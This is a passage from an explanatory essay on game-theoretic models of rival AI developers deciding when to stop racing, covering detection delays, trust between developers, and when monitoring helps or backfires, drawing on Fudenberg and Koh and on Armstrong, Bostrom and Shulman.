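The loss from delay doesn't shrink in the same way. While both developers race, their profits grow at 0.25 a year but they face a hazard rate of 1 a year, so the value of a joint stop falls at a rate of 0.75 a year. If that value is 10, each developer loses value at a rate of 7.5 a year, however fast detection is.

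In a simple war of attrition, a player is willing to keep waiting if its expected gain from the rival giving in at the next moment just covers its loss from waiting. The rival must therefore give in at a rate equal to the loss per unit of time divided by the prize. Here that is 7.5 divided by 7.5/ω, or about ω. If detection takes a week on average, each developer should hold out for about a week on average. The calculation is rough, partly because it ignores the possibility that the rival has already stopped unnoticed, which makes waiting less attractive.

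Once one developer has given in, the other takes a further 1/ω on average to find out. Both parts of the overshoot past the ceiling are thus of order 1/ω, so when detection is fast, doubling its speed roughly halves the overshoot. As the delay approaches zero, the overshoot does too, and the race again ends at the ceiling.

### A limit on the overshoot in any equilibrium

The rough calculation describes one way of playing the war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh also prove a limit on the expected overshoot in every equilibrium and for a wide range of profit functions. The limit holds if, during the race past the ceiling, the erosion between level developers stays above some minimum κ₀, so that falling behind always hurts, and the hazard and the erosion that a stopped developer suffers together stay below some maximum Λ.

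When ω is above

ω_cap = eΛ(r + Λ)/κ₀,

the expected overshoot is at most

1/ω + eΛ/[κ₀(ω − ω_cap)],

where e is about 2.718. In the calibration, κ₀ is 0.25 and Λ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so ω_cap is about 18.3. This corresponds to an average delay of about 20 days. At ω = 100, an average delay of just under four days, the limit is 0.01 + 0.17, or about 0.18 years. Racing for nine weeks past the ceiling carries a chance of disaster of about 16 per cent.

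The proof compares what a developer can secure by stopping now with the best it could get by continuing. A developer that stops loses value at a rate of at most Λ until its rival detects the stop, so it keeps at least a fraction 1 − Λ/ω of the value of an immediate joint stop. At ω = 100, that is 98.75 per cent. If it continues, the best possible outcome is that both developers stop as soon as either gives in, and that joint stop is worth less the later it happens. In equilibrium, continuing must be at least as good as stopping, so the expected delay must be short.

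Fudenberg and Koh first apply this argument to a stretch of time lasting 1/(r + Λ), which is about 0.74 years here. The chance that both developers are still racing at the end is at most ω_cap/ω, or about 18 per cent at ω = 100. The same bound applies to the next stretch, so the chance that both are still racing after two is at most about 3 per cent. Summing these bounds over all the stretches gives an upper bound on the expected time until one developer stops. The extra 1/ω covers the time the other developer takes to detect the stop.

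The limit is conservative. It can be compared with the latest joint stop that the developers could sustain in the calibration, calculated the same way as the 4.35 years above.

| Average delay | Latest joint stop | Chance of disaster by then | General limit on expected overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.35 years | 99% | None |
| 1 year | 10.6 months | 59% | None |
| 1 month | 33 days | 9% | None |
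| 1 week | 8 days | 2% | 5 months |
| 3.65 days | 4 days | 1% | 9 weeks |
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.3% | 15 days |

Joint stops on a fixed date are only one kind of equilibrium, so others may run later than the second column shows. But the gap suggests how loose the general proof's bound is. The proof covers every profit function that meets its two requirements, so it can assume only that the yearly cost of joint delay is at least κ₀, or 0.25 of the value at stake, while the true figure in this race is 0.75. It also assumes that the hazard has a maximum, so it doesn't cover races like the earlier numerical one, where the hazard grows without limit.

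When ω is above 1/15, no equilibrium of the exponential race lasts forever. When ω is above 18.3, the general proof also limits how far past the ceiling the developers might go on average. At an ω of 12, for example, the general proof gives no such limit, but endless racing is still impossible in equilibrium, and a developer that stops first can expect its rival to follow in about a month.

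## What doubt about a rival's rationality does when stops are seen at once

Slow detection makes endless racing possible, but it never rules out a joint stop between developers that know each other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each developer sees a stop at once but is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, no equilibrium includes a stop if trust (p) is low enough.

### Where the never-stopping type comes from

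The idea goes back to two papers published together in 1982, both about a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. If everyone knows that the chain is rational, it never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals might seem a sensible way to scare off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share. The rival in the second-last town can work this out, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

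Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain is a "strong" type that gains from fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because fighting lets it pass for a strong one, while sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong type keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

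Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different unusual type. Their unusual firm follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting, rather than having unusual tastes, and its rivals doubt whether they have understood its "options, motivation, and behavior". Fudenberg and Koh cite Kreps and Wilson as their model, but a type that races on whatever happens is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's.

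The way players learn about each other carries over to the race. A rational player and an unusual one can behave identically for a long time, and the other side has to judge from what it sees. If a rational developer would probably have stopped by now, one that is still racing looks more likely to be the type that never stops.

Unlike the chain store, a rational developer has no reason to cultivate a reputation for toughness. The chain store profits from seeming tough because its rivals stay away. A developer that seemed certain never to stop would only persuade its rival to keep racing, since the rival could not end the danger by stopping alone.

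Small doubts also matter less than in the chain-store game, because a developer stops only once, while the chain store can benefit from a reputation in many towns. If stops are detected instantly, a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the rival's rationality barely changes the race.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get "whatever one wishes" out of a model by choosing the small uncertainty cleverly, and their warning applies here too. If the odd type in the race were an imitator that never stopped first but always copied a stop, doubt would do no harm, because stopping first would work against either type. The results below depend on the assumption that the odd type ignores its rival's stop.

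### What the type can stand for

The type that never stops could be a developer that sees no danger, one that is forbidden to stop, one that cares more about winning than about surviving, or one whose investors would replace any manager who tried to halt it.

Calling a developer irrational is misleading if it only disagrees about the danger. In the earlier race with constant rates, the hazard is 1 and a developer's own-progress gain is 0.5. Suppose one developer instead puts the hazard at 0.45, which means a 36 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing rather than 63 per cent. If its rival stops, this developer values racing on alone at 1/(0.1 + 0.45 − 0.5) = 20 and stopping at 10, so it will race on, which is rational given its estimate of the hazard.

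Such a developer will not follow a rival's stop, but it is not quite a never-stopping type. It estimates that racing forever against an active rival is worth only 3.3, so it would still prefer a joint stop. If it expected its more worried rival to follow a stop but never to stop first, it would do best to stop first itself.

When the hazard grows over time, an optimist may also stop late instead of never. In the earlier numerical race, two developers that know the hazard can stop together at a level of 3.47. If one stops there but the other believes the hazard is half its true size, the optimist races on alone to about 4.40, which adds a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A developer that never stopped would make disaster certain.

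These differences matter when choosing a remedy. Better evidence about the danger might change an optimist's mind, and a change in the law might allow a developer to stop when it otherwise could not. In the model, p is fixed at the start and nothing can turn one type into the other.

### How much trust stopping first requires

Fudenberg and Koh study trust in the race with constant rates, where a rational developer always stops once its rival has stopped. A developer's value is V_R = 1.18 from racing forever, V_S(0) = 0.74 from stopping when its rival never stops, and 1/r = 10 from a joint stop.

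With instant detection, a developer that stops first gets 10 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it is not. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

p · (1/r) + (1 − p) · V_S(0) > V_R.

Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging gives a condition on the odds ℓ:

ℓ > [V_R − V_S(0)] / [1/r − V_R] = 0.436/8.82 ≈ 0.049.

The numerator is what the developer loses by stopping first if its rival never stops, and the denominator is what it gains if the rival is rational. The gain is about 20 times the loss, so stopping first is worthwhile if the probability that the rival is rational is above 4.7 per cent.

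Below the threshold of 4.7 per cent trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin. A developer can always get at least V_R by racing on and stopping only if it sees its rival stop. At this level of trust, stopping first is worth less than that, even on the most favourable assumption that every rational rival will follow at once. A rival that keeps racing never looks more likely to be rational than it did at the start, so waiting doesn't help. So neither developer stops first, which means neither stops at all.

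The threshold is this low because the calibration makes a joint stop so valuable. Substituting the formulas for the three values gives

rα / [(λ − α + β)(r + λ + β)].

Greater danger lowers the required probability and greater impatience raises it, as they do with the minimum transparency. With the other values unchanged, the required probability rises to 13 per cent at a hazard of 0.6, falls to 1.2 per cent at a hazard of 2, and rises to 23 per cent if the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1.

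### Why one developer has to go first

Above the threshold, the developers can avoid ruin if both are rational, but not by stopping at the same moment. Suppose both plan to stop today. A can wait an instant to see whether B stops. If B does, A stops too and has lost practically nothing. If B does not, A has learned that B is a never-stopping type and has avoided stopping alone. B can reason the same way, so stopping together is not an equilibrium even at 99 per cent trust, although it is one when rationality is common knowledge.

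The developers can still stop if one leads and the other follows. Suppose both expect A to stop at once if it is rational. B waits to see what A does. If A stops, B immediately stops too, but if A keeps racing, B concludes that A will never stop and keeps racing as well. A rational A can do no better than to stop at once, because delaying would not get B to stop first.

With trust at 50 per cent, this plan is worth 5.37 to A and 5.59 to B, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. B does slightly better because only A risks stopping when its rival never will. According to Fudenberg and Koh, only outcomes with a leader and a follower eliminate the chance that two rational developers race forever.

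### Why the chance of failure is squared

Without an agreed leader, two rational developers may each wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the odds are above the threshold, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most

(threshold/odds)².

The limit is 24 per cent at odds of 0.1 (about 9 per cent trust) and 1 per cent at odds of 0.5 (33 per cent trust).

The square appears because both developers have to hold off stopping. Consider an equilibrium in which each rational developer stops at the start with probability 1 − s and otherwise races on until it sees its rival stop. If neither stops at the start, each learns that its rival is either a type that never stops or a rational developer that raced on, so the odds that the rival is rational fall from ℓ to ℓs.

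If s is 0.049/ℓ, the odds fall exactly to the threshold. Neither developer then has a reason to be the first to stop later, and at the start each is indifferent between stopping and waiting. When ℓ is 0.1, s is about 0.49, so the probability that both hold back is 0.49 × 0.49, or 24 per cent. In that case they race until disaster, although each would have stopped immediately if the other had.

No equilibrium can do worse than this. Let s_A and s_B be the probabilities that A and B, if rational, never stop first. Suppose s_A is greater than 0.049/ℓ. Late in the race, a rational A that was ever going to stop first has almost certainly done so. If B has still seen no stop, the odds that A is rational are therefore close to ℓ · s_A, which is above the threshold. B now does better by stopping than by racing forever, and gains almost nothing by waiting for A to stop first. B will therefore stop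 at some point, so s_B is zero.

So either one developer is sure to stop eventually, or both s_A and s_B are at most 0.049/ℓ. The developers randomize independently, so the chance that both race forever is the product of the two probabilities, which is at most (0.049/ℓ)².

### Why doubt can do more damage than delay

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that imperfect trust is "more damaging" than delayed observation. Delayed observation alone adds a bad equilibrium but leaves the good ones in place, because each developer can still predict that the other will keep to an agreed date.

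A knows what a rational B would do, but doubt undermines this prediction because A can't tell by reasoning whether B is rational. Below the trust threshold, the risk that B is a type that never stops outweighs everything A could gain by stopping if B is rational, so no agreement on a date or a leader can make stopping worthwhile. A mediator could help two developers that know each other to be rational but detect stops slowly, because they only have to settle on the right equilibrium, but below the threshold there is no good equilibrium to recommend.

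Doubt and slow detection have different effects, but a race can withstand a great deal of either. In the calibration, doubt removes every good equilibrium only when each developer is more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will never stop, and ruin first becomes an equilibrium when detection takes 15 years. When stops are seen at once, 4.7 per cent trust is enough for a developer to stop first, but it needs more when detection is slow.

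### What trust cannot change

The squared limit applies only when both developers are in fact rational. If either is a never-stopping type, the frontier keeps moving and disaster eventually happens, whatever the other does. Both are rational with probability p², so the chance of survival is at most p². This ceiling follows from the model's assumptions and is separate from the limit that Fudenberg and Koh prove.

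| Chance that each developer is rational (p) | Odds | Value of stopping first | Highest chance that two rational developers race forever | Highest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | 1.11 | 100% | 0% |
| 9% | 0.1 | 1.58 | 24% | 0.8% |
| 17% | 0.2 | 2.31 | 6% | 3% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 3.83 | 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 5.37 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 9.07 | 0.003% | 81% |

At 17 per cent trust, two rational developers almost always stop. But the chance that both are rational is only 3 per cent, so the race still ends in disaster at least 97 times in 100. An even chance of survival requires each developer to have at least a 71 per cent chance of being rational, far above the 4.7 per cent that makes stopping first worth the risk. These figures also leave out the danger on the way to the ceiling, because this race starts with the coordination phase.

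The figure p² assumes that the two developers' types are independent. Rival developers may resemble each other, for instance because they read the same research on the danger or answer to similar investors. If they were always of the same type, the chance that both were rational would be p instead of p², and a rational developer would know that its rival was rational too.

In the model, p is both what each developer believes about its rival and the true chance that the rival is rational. Outside the model, the belief can be wrong. If two rational developers each give the other a 3 per cent chance of being rational, they will race until disaster happens, and correcting their beliefs would prevent it. If a developer is 90 per cent confident that its rival is rational, but the rival will never stop, the developer will stop first and receive 0.74 instead of 1.18. The disaster will still happen,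 and raising the developer's confidence further would not help.

### Reassurance between states

States face a similar problem when they can't tell whether a rival wants security or expansion. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even well-meaning states end up in conflict. In the race, assuming the worst means setting p to zero, which leads to ruin. Other scholars reply that a well-meaning state can find a signal that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to send.

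The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Such a state might, for example, cut its arms by an amount that an expansionist state would refuse to match.

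Fudenberg and Koh's developers have no such intermediate step, because they can only stop for good. Suppose they could also accept a short pause. If rational developers always accept it and developers that never stop accept it half the time, perhaps for the publicity, then seeing a rival accept doubles the odds that it is rational. Odds of 0.04, too low for anyone to stop first, would rise to 0.08, which is high enough for someone to do so.

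A pause of this kind changes what the developers believe about each other, but not whether they are rational. If the initial odds of 0.04 that each developer is rational were accurate, both are rational in only about 0.15 per cent of cases, and only those races can be saved. Reassurance would help far more if the developers had underestimated each other's rationality.

A signal can also reveal that a rival is untrustworthy. This is useful between states, because the state that finds out can arm itself or look for allies. A developer that finds out its rival will never stop can avoid stopping alone, but it cannot escape the disaster.

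## When the two remedies reinforce each other and when they trade off

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency and trust are "complements in some regions but substitutes in others". They don't define either term or identify the regions, but their formulas are exact enough to test the terms in two senses, one based on the amount required and the other on the return. The classification below is derived from those formulas, and Fudenberg and Koh don't state it themselves.

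When detection takes time and each developer also doubts that its rival is rational, the answer depends on how they try to stop. A developer that *stops first* halts in the hope that its rival will follow on detecting the stop. Developers that *stop together* halt on a common date without first seeing each other do so. Stopping first is worth V_S(ω) if the rival is rational and will follow on detecting the stop, and V_S(0) if the rival never stops. In the calibration used so far (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), it beats racing forever when the odds that the rival is rational are above

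0.049 · (ω + 1.35)/(ω − 0.067).

Stopping together has to beat *waiting to verify*, which means racing on and halting only once the rival's stop has been detected. If the rival stops on the date, waiting is worth (1 + 10ω)/(ω + 0.6), compared with 10 for a joint stop. If the rival never stops, waiting is worth 1.18 and stopping is worth 0.74. Stopping together therefore takes odds of at least

0.087 · (ω + 0.6).

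The second formula applies to average delays of up to four years. With slower news, the required odds stay at 0.074.

### Stopping first: less trust needed, and more gained from it

The two remedies are substitutes in the amount required, since faster news lowers the trust a developer needs to stop first, and more trust lets it tolerate slower news. With an average delay of five years, stopping first is worthwhile only if the developer puts the chance that its rival is rational above 36 per cent. That threshold falls to 11 per cent with a delay of one year and to 5.2 per cent with a delay of one month. At 10 per cent trust, the average delay must be under ten months, while at 50 per cent trust it can be as long as seven years.

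Transparency and trust are complements in the sense that each raises the return on the other. Neither helps unless the rival both hears the news in time and would respond to it. Raising trust by ten percentage points adds 0.39 to the value of stopping first when the average delay is a year, and 0.83 when it is a month. Cutting the delay from a year to a month adds 0.44 at 10 per cent trust and 2.19 at 50 per cent.

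The two findings are compatible because they apply to different goals, as with water and fertiliser on the vegetable plot. A regulator who wants the developers to be only just willing to stop first can use less of one remedy by using more of the other. If the regulator instead wants to make stopping first as attractive as possible, increasing both remedies gets the most from each.

### Stopping together: faster news does harm unless trust rises too

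If both rational developers stop on the agreed date, each receives the same payoff however quickly it learns what the other has done. Transparency matters only because it makes the agreement more tempting to break. A developer that races past the date loses little if it will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, and it avoids being the only one to stop if its rival never does.

The trust required therefore rises with transparency, from 8.7 per cent when the average delay is two years to 12 per cent at one year, 29 per cent at three months and 52 per cent at one month. In this sense the remedies are complements, because more transparency has to come with more trust.

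Extra trust, however, is worth less when news about the rival arrives faster. Ten more percentage points of trust add 0.36 to the advantage of stopping on the date over waiting to verify when the news takes a year, but only 0.08 when it takes a month. Fast news protects a developer that waits, so the developer gains less from being confident in advance.

| | By amount required | By return |
|---|---|---|
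| Stopping first | Substitutes: faster news lowers the trust required | Complements: faster news raises the return to trust |
| Stopping together | Complements: faster news raises the trust required | Substitutes: faster news lowers the return to trust |

The bottom row uses "reinforce" and "trade off" more loosely than usual, because both terms normally describe two things that help. But transparency hinders stopping together at every level of trust short of certainty.

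### The answer depends on the guarantee

A regulator might want either of two guarantees. The weaker one is that a *safe equilibrium* exists, in which two rational developers are certain to stop unless disaster comes first. The regulator would still have to steer the developers towards it, perhaps by proposing a date or naming which of them should stop first. The stronger guarantee is that no equilibrium makes disaster certain, so that even developers who are pessimistic about each other have some chance of stopping.

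Transparency always helps secure the stronger guarantee. An equilibrium in which nobody ever stops can persist only while stopping first is not worthwhile, and faster news makes stopping first more worthwhile at every level of trust. Once certain ruin is ruled out, faster news also lowers the limit on how often two rational developers race forever. The limit is still (threshold/odds)², but the threshold is now the odds needed to stop first at the given delay. At 50 per cent trust, that limit is 33 per cent when news is delayed by an average of five years, 1.5 per cent when the delay is one year and 0.3 per cent when it is one month.

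Either way of stopping satisfies the weaker guarantee, so the trust required is the lower of the two thresholds. Stopping together needs less trust when news is slow, and stopping first needs less when news is fast. Between these extremes, the trust required rises to a peak and then falls as news gets faster.

| Average delay | Trust needed for a safe equilibrium to exist | Trust needed to rule out certain ruin |
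|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.9% | No amount is enough |
| 5 years | 6.9% | 36% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 13 months | 12% | 12% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| No delay | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The two columns are equal at a delay of about 13 months, where ω is 0.914 and the required odds are 0.132. If news arrives sooner, any level of trust that allows a safe equilibrium also rules out certain ruin. If it arrives later, there is a range of trust in which the developers might stop together or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other.

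The effect of transparency on the two guarantees depends on the model. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets developers change speed at any time and uses a more permissive test of what counts as an equilibrium. In its model, a shorter observation lag makes restraint easier to sustain, but both developers racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag. Faster observation therefore helps with the weaker guarantee in this model but cannot provide the stronger one.

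### Four ranges of trust

The effect of speeding up the news from very slow to instant depends on where trust starts.

| Odds that a rival is rational | Trust | What happens as news gets faster | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.049 | Below 4.7% | Every equilibrium ends in ruin at any speed | None |
| 0.049 to 0.074 | 4.7% to 6.9% | Ruin until news is fast, then a safe equilibrium | At odds of 0.06, the delay must be under about eight weeks (ω = 6.7) |
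| 0.074 to 0.132 | 6.9% to 12% | A safe equilibrium, then ruin, then a safe equilibrium again | At odds of 0.09, ruin for delays between 28 months and 6.7 months (ω from 0.43 to 1.79) |
| Above 0.132 | Above 12% | A safe equilibrium at every speed | At odds of 0.25, certain ruin is also an equilibrium until the delay falls below 29 months |

Fudenberg and Koh prove where every equilibrium ends in ruin only for average delays of up to four years in this calibration. For longer delays, their chart extends the boundary unchanged at 0.074.

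In the third range, improving a monitoring system can destroy the only arrangement that would have worked. The payoffs at odds of 0.09 (8.3 per cent trust) show how.

| Average delay | Stopping together | Waiting to verify | Stopping first | Racing forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

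The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, while the last two assume that the rival keeps racing until it detects a stop.

With a delay of three years, stopping on the agreed date is worth more than waiting to verify, so two rational developers can keep an agreement. Stopping first would be a mistake, but neither has to do it. With a delay of one year, waiting to verify is worth more, so each developer would break the agreement. Neither would stop first either, because stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing forever is worth 1.18, so both keep racing. With a delay of three months, the agreement still fails, but stopping first is worth more than racing forever, so one developer can stop at once while the other waits for the news.

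The monitoring system is good enough to tempt each developer to check on its rival, but its one-year delay means stopping first is not worth the risk.

### A safe equilibrium can become less safe

A safe equilibrium returns when news travels fast enough, but it is worse than the one that disappeared because the danger now continues until the second developer learns that the first has stopped. At odds of 0.09, the safe equilibrium reappears when the average delay falls to 6.7 months. With that delay, the chance of disaster before the second developer notices is 36 per cent.

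The same loss occurs above 12 per cent trust, where a safe equilibrium exists at every speed. At odds of 0.2, or 17 per cent trust, the developers can stop together if news is delayed by more than about seven months on average. If news arrives slightly faster, each would rather wait to verify, so one has to stop first. The developer that waits is no worse off than under a joint stop, but the one that stops first gets a payoff of 1.60 instead of 2.28. Even if both are rational, there is a 37 per cent chance of disaster before the second one stops.

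Higher trust makes this loss smaller because it lets a joint stop hold until news is very fast. At 50 per cent trust, the stop holds until the average delay falls to about a month, at which point the chance of disaster while the second developer catches up is 8 per cent. At 90 per cent trust, it holds until the delay falls to under four days, and the chance is 1 per cent.

A regulator that speeds up detection should therefore make it much faster than the minimum needed to make stopping first worthwhile. If detection is only just fast enough, the developer that stops first will probably wait months for its rival to respond.

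### Limits to substitution

Each remedy can replace the other only in part, even for stopping first. The condition for being just willing to stop first can be rewritten as

(ℓ − 0.049) · (ω − 0.067) = 0.070.

Both brackets must be positive, which requires ω to exceed 0.067 (the minimum transparency ω̄) no matter how high trust is, and the odds to exceed 0.049 (the trust threshold with instant detection) no matter how fast the news is.

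The equation also gives the rate at which one remedy can replace the other. Halving the amount by which the odds exceed 0.049 doubles the amount by which ω has to exceed 0.067. A developer with plenty of one remedy can therefore give some of it up and need only a little more of the other, but a developer close to the minimum for that remedy would need much more of the other. Cutting the delay from a year to a month roughly halves the trust required, from 11 to 5.2 per cent, while eliminating the last month of delay lowers it by only another half a percentage point.

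Falling short of the trust limit is worse than falling short of ω̄. Developers that trust each other can still stop together when ω is below ω̄, but developers whose odds are below the trust limit of 0.049 have no way to stop together.

### A less dangerous technology and less patient developers

In the calibration used so far, faster news can eliminate a safe equilibrium only when trust is between 6.9 and 12 per cent. A developer in that range is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will never stop. That is an extreme view, so the problem might seem unlikely to matter in practice.

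Other values make it much harder to dismiss. Suppose the discount rate r rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the hazard λ falls from 1 to 0.6, while α stays at 0.5 and β at 0.25. The condition r > α − β then holds, which it did not before. The trust needed for a safe equilibrium is now 57 per cent when news is slow, peaks at 70 per cent when the average delay is about 16 months, and falls towards 27 per cent as news becomes instant.

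| Discount rate (r) | Hazard (λ) | Trust needed with slow news | Highest trust needed | Trust needed with instant news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 16% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 34% | 42% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 57% | 70% | 27% |

The lower hazard matters more than the higher discount rate. While a developer waits to verify that its rival has stopped, it loses value at a rate equal to the hazard minus the gain from its own progress. If the rival has in fact stopped, that loss is about 50 per cent a year with a hazard of 1, but only about 10 per cent a year with a hazard of 0.6. At the lower hazard, a developer can therefore justify checking on its rival for much longer, and it needs a good deal of trust before it will stop without checking.

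A more impatient developer needs more trust in its rival before it will stop, because it puts less value on future safe profits. A safe profit of 1 a year is worth 10 at a discount rate of 0.1 and 3.3 at 0.3, while the loss from stopping when the rival never does changes much less.

Patience has no effect, however, on how the two ends of the range compare. According to the formulas, the odds required with slow news are

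1 + β/(λ − α)

times the odds required with instant news. The ratio is 1.5 in the original calibration and 3.5 in the new one. The slow-news figure is the requirement for stopping together and the instant-news figure is the requirement for stopping first, so the ratio measures how much the best possible monitoring could save. It is largest when the danger only slightly exceeds the gain from progress and when falling behind is costly.

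Greater erosion lowers all three figures, as it lowers the minimum transparency. If β rises to 0.4 in the new calibration, the trust needed is 54 per cent with slow news, 59 per cent at the peak and 19 per cent with instant news. The requirement for instant news falls by the largest proportion, nearly a third.

In a race where the hazard grows, λ and α are equal at the ceiling, and the gap between them then widens. Just past the ceiling, developers lose almost nothing by waiting to verify, so those that doubt each other will struggle to stop together. With r at 0.1 and a hazard of 0.51, stopping together requires at least 85 per cent trust however slow the news is, while stopping first with instant news requires 18 per cent. This suggests that fast detection is most valuable early in the coordination phase, though the formulas assume a constant hazard and only approximate a race in which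 it rises.

### How wide the dangerous range of delays is

With the new values and 60 per cent trust, the developers have a safe equilibrium if the average delay is longer than about 35 months or shorter than about 13 months. For delays in between, every equilibrium ends in ruin. A monitoring scheme that cut the delay from three years to eighteen months would therefore leave two rational developers unable to end a race that they could have ended before.

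One company could plausibly have 60 per cent trust in another, and weak monitoring could plausibly result in a delay of eighteen months. But the race is still very dangerous at these values, with a 45 per cent chance of disaster each year.

Only the ratios between the rates affect the trust required. If the hazard, the discount rate, α and β were all a tenth as large, the trust percentages would stay the same and every delay would be ten times as long. Racing would then carry about a 6 per cent chance of disaster a year. At 60 per cent trust, the dangerous range would run from about 10 to 29 years. Almost any real monitoring system would detect a halt in less than 10 years, so improving it could not lead the developers to ruin.

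Whether faster news can backfire therefore depends on how quickly it travels relative to the race. A one-year delay is short if capabilities and danger build up over decades, but long if they build up over months. A regulator who does not know the pace of the race cannot tell from the delay alone which side of the dangerous range the developers are on.

### Which remedy to raise first

In the August revision of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that faster detection alone "need not solve the coordination problem". It helps developers that are confident their rivals will reciprocate, but can strengthen the incentive to wait when confidence is weaker. For a regulator who can raise only one remedy at a time, the order can matter as much as the final levels, as the second calibration shows with its wider ranges.

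If trust is below 27 per cent, faster news cannot produce a safe equilibrium, so the regulator has to raise trust before spending on monitoring can help.

If trust is between 27 and 57 per cent and news is slow, the developers have no safe equilibrium, but the regulator can create one by increasing either transparency or trust enough. Transparency alone would have to cut the average delay to below five months if trust is 40 per cent, and to about a month if trust is 30 per cent. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed might achieve this if they could confirm a halt within weeks, but annual audits would not. If the regulator raised only trust, it would have to reach at least 57 per cent, or about 60 per cent if the delay is three years.

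When trust is between 57 and 70 per cent, faster news can do harm, so trust should be raised first. For example, if trust is 65 per cent and the average delay in news is three years, a joint stop is possible. If the regulator cuts the delay to 16 months, the trust required rises to 69 per cent and a joint stop is no longer possible. Raising trust above 70 per cent beforehand would avoid this, because a safe equilibrium then exists whatever the delay.

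A balanced programme can also do worse than raising trust alone. Suppose trust starts at 55 per cent with a delay of three years, and the regulator raises trust to 65 per cent and cuts the delay to 16 months. Every equilibrium still ends in ruin. If the regulator had raised trust and left the delay at three years, the developers could have stopped together.

If the regulator cannot raise trust in time, it can still get past the dangerous range by making one large improvement in monitoring instead of several small ones. Gradual improvement would pass through that range, where nobody stops and each year carries a 45 per cent chance of disaster. At 65 per cent trust, the single improvement would have to cut the delay to below about 14 months.

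Above 70 per cent trust, transparency should come first. A safe equilibrium already exists, but the developers may still expect each other to race. More trust cannot remove that risk while the average delay exceeds 28 months, the limit set by ω̄ in this calibration. At 80 per cent trust, certain ruin stops being an equilibrium once the delay falls below about 20 months.

Even then, a regulator that can arrange a joint stop should do so before speeding up detection. A joint stop ends the danger at once if both developers are rational, and faster detection may later make a joint stop impossible to arrange. If stopping is permanent, better monitoring can't draw developers that have halted back into the race.

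These recommendations take the formulas further than Fudenberg and Koh do, because the formulas treat transparency and trust as fixed for the whole race. Developers would probably see a reform coming. If detection is slow today but due to become fast next year, a developer has an extra reason to put off stopping, since it will soon be able to check on its rival quickly. Announcing a long programme of improvements could therefore weaken an agreement before any of them took effect.

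The recommendations also assume that a reform changes only one remedy. But an evaluator with an employee's access might both report a halt sooner and find that the company's managers take the danger seriously and are free to stop, which would give rivals better grounds for trust. In the second calibration, the developers have a safe equilibrium after trust rises from 65 to 75 per cent and the delay falls from three years to 16 months. The harm arises when rivals learn of a halt sooner but get no better evidence about whether a company would be willing to stop.

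## Information about how advanced a rival is

So far, transparency has meant how soon a developer learns that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that both developers advance at the same known speed, so each can work out the other's level from the time elapsed and only has to learn whether the other has stopped. In practice, a company may not know whether it is months ahead of its rival or months behind.

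Past the ceiling, a rational developer that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop too, but a developer that learns how advanced its rival is finds out how much it could gain by hurrying. In several models, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous even when every developer is rational and knows that the others are.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which no team can stop. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

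A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which can easily decide a race when capabilities range from 0 to 1 but seldom does when they range from 0 to 10.

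Suppose neither of two teams knows any capabilities, including its own. They choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e), so both teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least 2e. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build.

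If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team chooses the least safety because it would rarely win otherwise and therefore has little to lose by adding risk. The more capable team still wins, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak.

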